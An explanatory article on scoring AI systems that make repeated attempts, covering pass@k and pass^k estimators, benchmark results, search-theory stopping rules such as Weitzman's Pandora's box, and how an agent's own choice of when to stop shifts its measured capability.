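# Measuring AI capability when systems can retry: stopping rules, retry costs and repeated-attempt scores

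## Repeated attempts and how they are scored

In repeated-attempt evaluation, an AI system tries the same task several times and its score depends on all the results together. Evaluators use it because language models produce their output partly by chance, so a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The best-known score of this kind, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from research on models that write code, and evaluators now also apply it to mathematics, professional work and safety testing.

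Two runs of the same model on the same task can end differently, even at a setting meant to remove chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which automated tests decide whether a repair works. The task was to let users loop directly over the pages produced by Paginator, a component of the Python web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, was set to zero, so in theory the runs should have been identical. They matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", and their first commands differed. In one run, the model looked only inside the file it expected to matter,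 put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests.

One run suggests that the model can't do this task, and the other suggests that it can. It is therefore sensible to describe the model's capability on the task as a probability, which requires a few terms. A task is a problem whose outcome someone can check. An attempt is one complete try at the task, ending in a checkable answer. The verifier is whatever determines whether an attempt succeeded, such as unit tests, an answer key or another model. The success probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt passes. A retry budget is a limit on the attempts, tokens or money used on one task. A stopping rule determines, after each attempt, whether to try again.

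The value of p depends on the model and its settings, tools and limits. With one set of tools, Bjarnason and colleagues measured an average success rate of 31.4 percent for the coding model DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature and 20.4 percent at temperature zero. Limits also affect p. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) count any attempt that runs past 250 steps as a failure in *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark of tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers.

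### Four measures

The simplest measure, pass@1, is the probability that one attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. For a single task it equals p. It is the relevant measure for a user who will run the system once and accept the result. Many published pass@1 figures are based on one run per task, which makes them noisy. Across twelve configurations with ten runs each, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst runs of the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points over the whole benchmark.

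Pass@k answers a different question, whether the system finds a solution at all within k tries. If attempts are independent, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, so for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. A system that fails nine times in ten looks fairly capable when it has ten attempts and a verifier to pick out a correct one.

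When a user needs the system to work every time, the relevant measure is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents. The paper contrasts pass@k, which measures whether an agent can find a solution, with pass^k, which measures whether it is consistent across many customers who bring the same request. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k is p^k. An agent with p = 0.9 has a 43 percent chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row, so it will more often than not fail at least once in eight attempts.

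When a task has no pass mark, only better and worse answers, the natural measure is the best score of k attempts. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses it for 156 open-ended computer science problems, each scored from 0 to 100 against a trivial baseline and, usually, a human expert's solution. On the research problems, Claude Opus 4.5 led on a single attempt, with 29.40 against 28.39 for GPT 5.1 Thinking, but GPT 5.1 Thinking led on the best of five, with 47.21 against 44.47. If F(x) is the chance that one attempt scores x or less, the best of k independent attempts exceeds x with probability 1 − F(x)^k, which is pass@k with success defined as scoring above x. The measure therefore favours models whose scores vary more. A model that always scores 50 still has 50 after five attempts, while one whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 has the same average but an expected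 best of about 83.

All these formulas apply to one task at a time, so averaging over tasks has to come last. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming exercises that its model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Applying the formula for ten attempts to their average, 0.36, would give a pass@10 of 99 percent. Calculated separately, the values are practically 100, 84 and 5 percent, which average 63 percent. Retries help little on the hardest exercise and are almost unnecessary on the easiest. Differences in difficulty also raise pass^k. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 percent of single attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25 percent. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2 percent.

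APEX-Agents is useful for comparing the pass measures because Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on each of 480 tasks. They rank agents by pass@1 and describe pass@8 as an "indicative ceiling" on capability. The four leading agents, all models from before February 2026, scored as follows.

| Agent | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | pass^8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0 | 36.7 | 13.4 |
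| GPT-5.2 | 23.0 | 40.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4 | 37.3 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4 | 34.0 | 8.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 tie on one attempt, but Gemini 3 Pro scores higher when at least one of eight attempts must succeed (pass@8), and Claude Opus 4.5 scores higher when all eight must succeed (pass^8). The pass@8 figures are uncertain by about four points either way, so the changes in order may be partly due to chance. Chance does not explain the gap between the two columns, since each of these agents has a pass@8 at least two and a half times its pass^8, calculated from the same recorded attempts.

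### Estimating pass@k from a record

Measures of this kind have included a retry budget from the beginning. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs and reported its "success rate at B", the share of programs it got right within B trials. The system tried candidate programs in order of likelihood until one passed the public tests or the budget ran out. With 100 trials, the success rate rose from about a quarter to 44.7 percent. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI then gave pass@k its standard form. Their model Codex solved 28.8 percent of the 164 exercises in a new benchmark, HumanEval, with one sample each, and 70.2 percent with 100 samples. According to *Don't Pass@k* (2025), the measure then became the usual choice for mathematical reasoning and spread to safety work such as jailbreak testing, where evaluators try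 to bypass a model's safeguards.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. The result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts per task, with n at least as large as k (they used 200, for k up to 100), counted the c successes, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures.

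This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. For any k of the n attempts chosen before seeing the results, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^k. The expected share of all-failing selections is therefore also (1 − p)^k, and subtracting it from 1 gives pass@k. This argument requires n to be fixed in advance. If an agent stops at its first success, n depends on the results, and the estimator is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

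Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task and two succeed, and an evaluator wants pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.2 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672. This plug-in estimate is equivalent to drawing five attempts with replacement, so the same failure can appear twice.

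The plug-in figure may look like the safer of the two, and if p really is 0.2 it happens to be exactly right for this record. Across all the records that a task with p = 0.2 can produce in ten attempts, it is too low:

| Successes in 10 | Probability | Standard estimator | Plug-in formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
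| 4 | 0.088 | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 0.006 | 1.000 | about 0.99 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.672 | 0.594 |

The true value is 0.672. The plug-in formula falls eight points short because pass@k flattens out as p rises, so a lucky record raises the estimate less than an unlucky one lowers it. More attempts shrink the gap, so an evaluator who used this formula could raise a model's score just by sampling it more. Chen and colleagues found that the gap had not fully closed even with n more than five times k.

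The unbiased estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), while the shortcut (c/n)^k is too high on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 507 tasks and 20 trials of each, gives both formulas.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that n should be reasonably large relative to k for the estimate to be stable. Running that many trials is often impractical for agent benchmarks. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, reports pass@3 and pass^3 from three trials per task, so each task contributes either 0 or 1 to each score, with no averaging within a task. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) also reports pass^3 from three trials per task on the benchmark Claw-Eval, and uses a single run per task on four other benchmarks.

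### What pass@k takes for granted

Reading pass@k as a measure of capability assumes that someone outside the system sets the number of attempts, that the attempts are independent, that the verifier recognises success without error, and that attempts cost nothing. The first three assumptions affect whether the score is correct, while the fourth affects what it means.

On a benchmark, the evaluator can guarantee the first assumption by choosing n and running all n attempts regardless of the results. Few people work this way outside benchmarks. A programmer stops asking for repairs once one works, and may give up after nine failures. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which uses 322 real freelance jobs, is closer to ordinary practice. It allows another attempt only on jobs that fail, up to a cap on rounds and on cost, and the procedure can end early if the score has not improved. The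 paper numbers the attempts k = 1 and k = 2 in the style of pass@k, but in its procedure the number of attempts depends on the results.

The attempts in UpBench are not independent either, because the agent receives its previous submission and a human expert's comments before it tries again. Attempts are independent only if nothing carries over from one to the next. E-Bench ensures this by starting each trial from a fresh copy of its database. The attempts can come from different systems. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of debugging tools, extends the estimator to one run from each of k different agents, though its proof still requires the runs to be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases as n in the formula, because all the tests run on a single submission belong to one attempt.

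Chen and colleagues note that pass@k can be seen as the score when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of k samples. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5 percent of HumanEval problems when the tests were used to choose among 100 samples, but only 44.5 percent when the chosen sample was the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. Tests are often available for code, but in much other work the verifier is a person or another model, and either can be wrong.

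None of the formulas includes cost. Pass@k never falls as k grows, so it gives no reason to stop retrying. The scores also omit differences in cost between systems. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash used nearly five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 for a pass@1 one point higher. Anyone who pays for attempts will weigh the price of the next one against the value of a success, and will stop at some point. Two users with the same model and the same p can then record different success rates because one of them could afford more attempts or cared more about the result. This leaves open what a repeated-attempt score measures when attempts cost something and someone chooses when to stop.

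## When another attempt is worth its cost

Whether to stop or try again is the central problem of search theory, a branch of economics that dates from 1961. Its standard examples are a shopper who can visit another store in the hope of a lower price, and an unemployed worker who can turn down one job in the hope of a better one. In both cases, trying again takes time or money and has an uncertain result. The same is true for an AI system, so the theory applies with little change.

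*The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) started the field with a problem about shopping. Sellers of the same good ask different prices. Chicago car dealers, for example, quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. To find the lowest price, a buyer has to visit sellers, which takes time. In Stigler's simplest example, half of all sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller expects to pay $2.50. The expected lowest price falls to $2.25 after two visits, $2.125 after three and $2.0625 after four, so each extra visit saves half as much as the one before. The chance of finding a $2 seller within n visits is 1 − 0.5^n, which is the formula for pass@k with p = 0.5.

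In Stigler's solution, a buyer keeps visiting sellers until one more visit would cost as much as it is expected to save. If a visit costs 10 cents, a buyer who wants one unit should visit three sellers, since a fourth visit would save only 6.25 cents on average. A buyer who wants ten units saves ten times as much per visit and should visit six.

Stigler's buyer chooses the number of visits in advance, like an evaluator who fixes k. This is wasteful when results arrive one at a time, because a buyer who finds a $2 seller on the first visit has no reason to make the other two. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, let the searcher decide after each result whether to continue. In the simplest version, a worker knows how wages vary for people with the same skills, pays a fixed cost for each job offer, and accepts or rejects each offer as it comes. The best policy is to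 set one critical wage and take the first offer that reaches it.

### The reservation value

Economists call this critical level the reservation value. To derive it for an AI system, suppose that each attempt costs c and produces a score X from the same known distribution, and that the user can keep the best score so far. The cost has to be in the same units as the score. If one point is worth $10 to the user and an attempt costs 20 cents, then c = 0.02 points.

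Let y be the best score so far. Another attempt improves on it by X − y if X is higher, and by nothing if X is lower, so the gain is max(X − y, 0). The expected gain, E[max(X − y, 0)], is the average of this quantity over all the scores that the attempt might produce. It shrinks as y rises, because a better score is harder to beat. The reservation value z is the score at which the expected gain has fallen to exactly the cost of an attempt:

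E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

The best stopping rule is to continue while the best score so far, y, is below z and to stop at the first score of at least z. If y is below z, one more attempt brings in more on average than it costs, so it can't be right to stop now. If y is at least z, the next attempt brings in no more on average than it costs. The same is true of every later attempt, because the best score never falls and each attempt has to beat a score of at least y. No series of further attempts is therefore worth more than its expected cost. A searcher who follows this rule is a cost-optimal searcher, one whose stopping rule maximises the expected value of the result minus the cost of the attempts.

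Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 make the calculation easy. An attempt beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats z by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives

z = 1 − √(2c).

With c = 0.02, z is 0.8. One attempt in five reaches that level, so the searcher makes five attempts on average. If the cost per attempt falls to 0.005, z rises to 0.9 and the average number of attempts rises to ten. The average total cost still falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

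When c = 0.02, the accepted score lies between 0.8 and 1 and averages 0.9. Subtracting 0.10 for five attempts leaves 0.8, which is z again. McMillan and Rothschild (1994) show in *Search*, a survey of the theory, that the reservation value always equals the expected net result of searching in the best way when the number of attempts is unlimited. The searcher therefore accepts a score when it is worth at least as much as starting afresh. Being able to go back to an earlier attempt makes no difference, since every earlier score was below z and z has not changed.

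Choosing the number of attempts in advance does worse than using the stopping rule. The expected best of n evenly spread scores is n/(n + 1). With c = 0.02, the best fixed number is six, which gives an expected score of 0.857 at a cost of 0.12, or 0.737 net. A fixed plan would need nine attempts to reach the average score of 0.9 that the stopping rule reaches with five.

McCall also used the theory to explain why some unemployed people don't look for work. If the cost of an offer is high enough, the reservation wage drops below the value of staying at home, and the best policy is not to search. In the example with scores from 0 to 1, this happens when c exceeds 0.5, the average score of a single attempt.

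McCall also showed that people who overestimate the wages open to them set their critical wage too high and stay unemployed longer than they expected, and longer than they would if they knew the truth. Suppose, in the scoring example, that the searcher wrongly thinks scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.1. With c = 0.02, it sets z at 0.89 and expects to make about five attempts, but needs about nine. A searcher who thinks scores reach 1.3 sets z at 1.07. No attempt can score that high, so this searcher never stops unless it learns from the results.

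### Pandora's box

A user can often choose among several systems with different prices and score distributions. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this more general problem, which he named after Pandora. In it, Pandora faces several closed boxes, and for each one she knows the cost of opening it and the probabilities of the rewards it might contain. She opens boxes one at a time and, when she stops, keeps only the best reward she has found.

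Weitzman proved that a simple procedure is optimal, so she doesn't have to plan for every possible sequence of results. She calculates a reservation value for each box from the same equation as before, using only that box's cost and probabilities. She always opens the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stops as soon as her best reward exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. Repeated attempts by one system are the special case in which all the boxes are identical, so every attempt has the same reservation value, even if the number of attempts is limited.

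Weitzman's own example shows why the order matters. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives a version without interest rates. Box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Box A is cheaper, safer and worth more on average, but box B has the higher reservation value. A's is 70, because 0.5 × (100 − 70) = 15, and B's is 140, because 0.2 × (240 − 140) = 20. Opening B first earns 78 on average after costs, because the searcher can skip A if B contains 240. Opening A first earns 75, because B is still worth opening whatever A contains, so the searcher always pays for both boxes.

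Only the upper part of a distribution affects its reservation value, so making box B's bad results even worse would not change its place in the order. A model that usually fails but occasionally produces an excellent answer may therefore be the right one to try first, if the user can recognise that answer and otherwise fall back on a steadier model.

Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, give a short proof of Weitzman's result and credit the proof to Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl. By definition, the cost of opening a box equals the average amount by which its reward exceeds its reservation value. Paying the cost is therefore equivalent to opening the box for free and giving up any part of the reward above the reservation value. No searcher can do better than collecting the largest of these capped rewards, and Weitzman's procedure does this. In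 the example, A's capped reward is 55 or 70 and B's is 0 or 140. The average of the larger one is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, as before.

Weitzman acknowledged that the result has limits. If Pandora can open only one of the two boxes, she should choose A, which earns 62.5 on average, compared with 28 for B. The procedure also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, and that she opens them one at a time. Repeated attempts by an AI system often break both assumptions, because each failure is a sign that the task may be hard, and it is easy to run many attempts at once.

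### Pass/fail tasks

On a task with a pass mark, an attempt either succeeds or has no value. Suppose the searcher knows p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Let V be the value of a success and c the cost of an attempt. The average value of an attempt is pV, so an attempt is worth making if pV is greater than c.

If the first attempt fails, the second has the same cost, success probability and possible reward. The searcher cannot recover the cost of the first attempt. So if the first attempt was worth making, another is worth making after any number of failures.

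Suppose that p = 0.01, a success is worth $200 and an attempt costs $1. Each attempt is worth $2 on average, so the searcher should try. It will need 100 attempts on average and make an expected profit of $100. There is about a 5 percent chance that the first 300 attempts all fail. The searcher will then have spent $300, more than a success is worth, but should still continue because the next attempt costs $1 and is worth $2 on average. The expected profit from further attempts is still $100.

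Weitzman's formula for a pass/fail box gives the same result. The reservation value is V − c/p, the value of a success minus the average cost of obtaining one. This value is positive when pV exceeds c, and a failure doesn't change it. When several systems could produce the same success, the searcher should start with the one that has the highest success probability per dollar.

A searcher who knows p therefore either never tries or keeps trying until it succeeds. McMillan and Rothschild explain that the decision stays the same because a searcher who rejects a result is back where it started. A change in the cost or the expected results would alter the decision. Without such a change, a searcher may still quit after some attempts for two common reasons. It may run out of budget. With enough money for ten attempts, it continues until it succeeds or has failed ten times, so its chance of success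 is pass@10. Alternatively, it may not know p and may take each failure as a sign that p is low.

### Learning from failure

To see how failures change the decision, suppose that the searcher initially considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, a prior being a belief held before any results arrive. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, so after n failures each value of p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n. Low values count for more and more. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is the weighted average of p:

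∫p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The chance is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two and 1/10 after eight.

The same numbers apply to a large collection of tasks whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first attempt solves half of them, mostly easy ones. The remaining tasks are harder on average, so the second attempt solves only a third of them, even though no individual task has become harder. After n attempts, 1/(n + 1) of the tasks are still unsolved.

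On a pass/fail task with a reliable verifier, the searcher can decide whether to try again by comparing the value of the next attempt with its cost. In many other problems that involve learning, looking only one step ahead is a mistake, because an attempt that isn't worth its cost by itself may reveal that later attempts are worthwhile. Here, only a success can raise the estimate of p, and a success ends the search. A failure lowers the estimate or leaves it unchanged, so once the next attempt is not worth its cost, no later one will be.

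With a uniform prior, the searcher continues after n failures as long as V/(n + 2) is greater than c. If V = 9.5c, the next attempt after seven failures is worth 9.5c/9, or about 1.06c, so the searcher makes an eighth. If that fails too, the next attempt is worth 9.5c/10, or 0.95c, and the searcher quits. A searcher with this prior gives up after roughly V/c − 1 failures, so one that values a success ten times as highly makes about ten times as many attempts before giving up.

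If the success probability p of this task is 0.12, quitting after eight failures is a mistake in hindsight, because another attempt is worth 0.12 × 9.5c = 1.14c. A searcher who knew this would never quit. Quitting is still the best decision available to a searcher who does not know p.

A searcher that starts with more pessimistic beliefs quits earlier. With V = 9.5c, a searcher that starts with a uniform prior quits after eight failures. If it instead starts with the belief it would have held after two failures, its initial estimate is 1/4 and it quits after six. If it starts with the belief it would have held after eight failures, its initial estimate is 1/10 and it never makes an attempt.

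When a searcher should quit depends on more than the initial estimate. The table shows four beliefs under which the first attempt has a 25 percent chance of success, again with V = 9.5c.

| Belief before the first attempt | Chance of success after two failures | Quits after |
|---|---|---|
| p is certainly 0.25 | 0.25 | never |
| p is close to 0.25 (beta distribution with parameters 25 and 75) | 0.245 | 138 failures |
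| p is probably low but could be anything (density proportional to (1 − p)²) | 0.167 | 6 failures |
| The task is impossible with probability one half, and otherwise p = 0.5 | 0.10 | 2 failures |

A searcher who is nearly certain of the success probability p learns little from a few failures, while one who suspects that the task is impossible learns a great deal from two. Both make cost-optimal choices given their beliefs.

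### When the scores themselves are uncertain

Learning is more complicated when attempts receive graded scores. Stigler remarked that a buyer in a completely new market would have no idea how much search is reasonable, but he left the problem for others to explore. Rothschild (1974) addressed this problem in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*. His buyer knows which prices are possible but not how common each one is, and updates an initial belief with every price quoted.

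Such buyers generally become less choosy as they search. After a run of high prices, a buyer infers that low ones are rare and becomes more willing to accept a price that seemed too high before. Rothschild showed that in this model there is a maximum number of searches, by which point the buyer has either found an acceptable price or become discouraged enough to accept any price. Quitting after eight failures is the pass/fail counterpart of this discouragement, except that a failed attempt leaves nothing to accept, so the searcher stops without a result.

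Rothschild also found that the best policy may no longer have a single cut-off. For example, a model might face two kinds of task. It always scores 40 on one kind, and scores 60 or 100 with equal probability on the other. Each attempt costs 5 points, and the searcher doesn't know which kind of task it has. If the model scores 40, further attempts are useless, so the searcher should accept the score. If it scores 60, the next attempt has an even chance of reaching 100. The expected gain is 20 points for a cost of 5, so the searcher should try again, even though it would accept the lower score of 40.

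This can't happen if the buyer's initial belief belongs to the Dirichlet family, a standard set of distributions that extends the uniform prior on p to more than two outcomes. The buyer then always has a cut-off price, although it changes as the buyer learns. In Rothschild's model, buyers become choosier when the cost of searching falls, whatever their initial beliefs.

### Stopping rules for language models

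Researchers have recently applied this theory to language models, where the usual practice is best-of-N sampling. The system generates a fixed number N of responses and keeps the one scored highest by a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. The new methods replace the fixed N with a stopping rule, which specifies when the software controlling the language model should stop requesting responses. When models stop by themselves is a separate empirical question.

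Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat responses as identical Pandora's boxes. If the distribution of rewards were known, the software could calculate z and stop at the first reward to reach it. Since it isn't, their method estimates the distribution from the responses already generated and calculates an upper confidence bound for z, a value that z is unlikely to exceed. It stops once the best reward is above this bound. The bound starts loose and tightens as responses accumulate.

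Using an upper bound on z protects against underestimating it, which is the more harmful error because the software then stops too early and never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. An overestimate makes the software generate some extra responses, which improve the estimate. For exponentially distributed rewards, Kalayci and colleagues prove that, as long as the bound holds, the expected loss compared with a searcher who knows the distribution is at most about the average reward of one response, ignoring logarithmic factors.

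Reward models score responses to different prompts on very different scales, so an excellent reward for one prompt may be poor for another. The method therefore compares each response's reward with an estimate of the 99th percentile of rewards for the same model's responses to the same prompt. It assumes that the user is certain to accept a response at or above this benchmark, and assigns lower acceptance probabilities to lower rewards. It can then weigh the cost of a response against the value of an accepted one.

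Kalayci and colleagues used 100 prompts from each of two public datasets, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. For each of the 1,600 combinations of prompt, language model and reward model, they generated 960 responses and replayed them in 100 random orders. In one test, they set a target acceptance rate, ran the adaptive method, and found the fixed N that reached the same average rate on the same prompt. For targets of 75 percent or more, the adaptive method needed 15 to 35 percent fewer responses, and the reduction was largest at the highest targets.

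This comparison is demanding because the fixed N was chosen separately for each prompt, so the adaptive method could not gain by moving effort from easy prompts to hard ones. Its savings came only from stopping early after a lucky response and continuing after unlucky ones. A company that uses one N for all prompts might save more. In a second test, both methods used the same average number of responses per prompt. The adaptive method produced the higher reward in more than 54 percent of comparisons for most cost levels, counting ties as half.

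*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian learning of the kind that Rothschild studied. It assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. The method generates three responses to form a first estimate, updates the estimate after each further response, and stops when the expected benefit of continuing no longer exceeds the cost, or after 32 responses. It stops early when the rewards are close together, because a much better response is unlikely, and continues for longer when they vary widely. An unusually bad response would make the spread look larger and prolong the search needlessly, so the method replaces extremely low rewards with the current average. This is consistent with Weitzman's finding that the lower end of a distribution does not affect its reservation value.

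Wan and colleagues compared BEACON with a fixed best-of-32 baseline on three sets of math problems. The table gives average accuracy with one of their two reward models.

| Model | One response (%) | Best of 32 (%) | BEACON (%) | Responses used by BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.0 | 33.4 | 32.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 6.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89.0 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 5.0 |

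BEACON used about half as many responses as the fixed method on the weakest model and 84 percent fewer on the strongest, and lost about one point of accuracy or less. These savings are much larger than those Kalayci and colleagues reported, but the baselines differ. Kalayci and colleagues compared their method with the smallest fixed number of responses that reached the same quality, while Wan and colleagues compared BEACON with 32 responses, which may be far more than a strong model needs. For Grok 3 Mini, a fixed best of 5 or 6 might also have come close to the best of 32. If so, much of the saving would come from choosing a smaller number and not from the stopping rule.

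### Attempts in parallel

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that deciding after each attempt whether to try again makes the user wait for one response before the next begins. Running attempts at the same time is faster but may waste money, because the whole batch must be paid for even if the first attempt succeeds.

Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Batched Pandora's Box*. In their model, each batch has a setup cost on top of the cost of each attempt, and all its results arrive together. The setup cost can stand for waiting time or the expense of starting the computers. If the searcher can query the same systems repeatedly, a version of Weitzman's rule still holds. Every possible batch has a reservation value, calculated as if the batch were a single box. The best policy is to keep running the batch with the highest reservation value until a result reaches that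 value.

For one system on a pass/fail task, the best batch size is the one with the lowest average cost per success. Suppose each attempt has a known success probability of 0.1 and costs $1, and each batch has a setup cost of $5. A batch of k attempts costs 5 + k dollars and contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9^k, so the average cost per success is (5 + k)/(1 − 0.9^k). Single attempts cost $60 per success, while batches of eight, the best size, cost about $22.80. Without the setup cost, single attempts would be best at $10 per success, and batches of eight would cost about $14. Dughmi and colleagues show that, in general, batches have no advantage over single attempts when starting a batch is free.

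Running two different systems in a batch can be worthwhile even when neither is worth running alone. In one of their examples, the setup cost is 10 and each of two options costs 1. The first option yields 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the second always yields 9. Running the first alone loses 1 on average, and running the second alone loses 2. Running both costs 12, and the better of the two results averages 18.1, because the second option still yields 9 when the first yields nothing.

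Finding the best mixture is hard when there are many systems. Dughmi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any batch is worth running is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Ranking the systems by their individual reservation values and batching those next to each other in the ranking can miss the only profitable combination. Dughmi and colleagues do provide an efficient method with a weaker guarantee. If its costs are counted at about 63 percent of their true amount, its expected net result is at least as good as that of the best possible policy at full cost, within an error that can be made as small as desired.

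## How an agent's choice to stop changes its measured capability

If an agent chooses when to stop, its score depends on retry costs and the value of a success, as well as its ability. How much this distorts a comparison depends on who decides when to stop.

### Who decides when to stop

In standard pass@k, the evaluator fixes the number of attempts, so a model cannot change its score by making more or fewer. The score becomes distorted when the agent, the developer or the user helps decide how many attempts to make.

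During a run, meaning one continuous session of work on a task, an agent can decide when to stop. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the evaluator sets the maximum number of attempts, but the model decides when each one ends. According to AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a page of the software's documentation, a run of its standard agent normally ends when the model calls a function named "submit". By default the model may submit once. If the evaluator allows three submissions, the software scores each one and lets the model continue after a wrong answer. If the model stops using its tools without submitting, the software sends a message asking it to carry on or submit.

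An agent that can choose when to stop affects its own score even when the evaluator fixes the number of runs. If it quits after ten minutes on a run that would have succeeded after an hour, the evaluator records a failure. Quitting early in this way lowers p, the probability that a run succeeds, so a pass@k calculated from such runs depends on both how well the agent works and how long it works.

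Developers decide how many times to test a system and which results to publish, while users decide how many attempts to pay for. Anthropic's *CLI commands*, a guide to running Claude from the command line, lists an option that limits the number of turns an agent may take. Records from everyday use include runs under many such limits, so two equally capable systems can have different success rates because their customers set different limits.

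### Scored tasks

The size of the distortion is easiest to calculate for tasks with graded scores. Take again an agent whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a reservation value of z = 1 − √(2c) when each attempt costs c. The score it accepts then lies anywhere between z and 1 with equal likelihood, so its average final score is

(1 + z)/2 = 1 − √(c/2).

An agent with a cost of 0.02 per attempt averages 0.90, as before, and one with a cost of 0.08 averages 0.80. The two agents could be copies of the same model. If an attempt costs 20 cents, that is 0.02 when a perfect score is worth $10 and 0.08 when it is worth $2.50. Both copies stop at the right time given their costs, yet a leaderboard scored out of 100 would show one of them ten points ahead.

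The distortion can also rank a worse agent above a better one. Suppose agent A has scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a cost of 0.005 per attempt. Agent B is better, with scores spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, but has a cost of 0.08 per attempt. B's expected gain from another attempt is (1 − z)²/1.8, because its scores cover a range of 0.9. Setting this equal to 0.08 gives a reservation value of 0.62 and an average final score of 0.81.

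| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of one attempt | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Average best of 5 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Average best of 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Average number of attempts when the agent decides | 10 | 2.4 |
| Average final score when the agent decides | 0.95 | 0.81 |

B leads for every fixed number of attempts, but A leads by 14 points when each agent decides when to stop. Their retry costs differ by a factor of 16 in this example, but a much smaller difference can change the order. If an agent's scores are spread evenly between a and 1 and its retry cost is c, its average final score is 1 − √((1 − a)c/2). B therefore falls behind A once its retry cost is more than 1/0.9 times A's, or about 11 percent higher.

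If the record includes every attempt, an evaluator can partly correct for the agents' stopping choices by comparing first attempts. Each agent makes its first attempt before seeing any result, so the average first score is 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B, whatever their retry costs. This comparison ranks the agents correctly, but it doesn't measure how much either one gains from retries.

### Pass/fail tasks

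On a pass/fail task with a reliable verifier, an agent that stops early only after a verified success has the same pass@k as one that always makes all k attempts. Once one attempt has succeeded, the remaining attempts can't change pass@k.

If an agent gives up after m failures, with m smaller than k, the reported pass@k is actually pass@m. For example, if each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, an agent that quits after three failures succeeds 27 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent if it kept trying for up to ten attempts.

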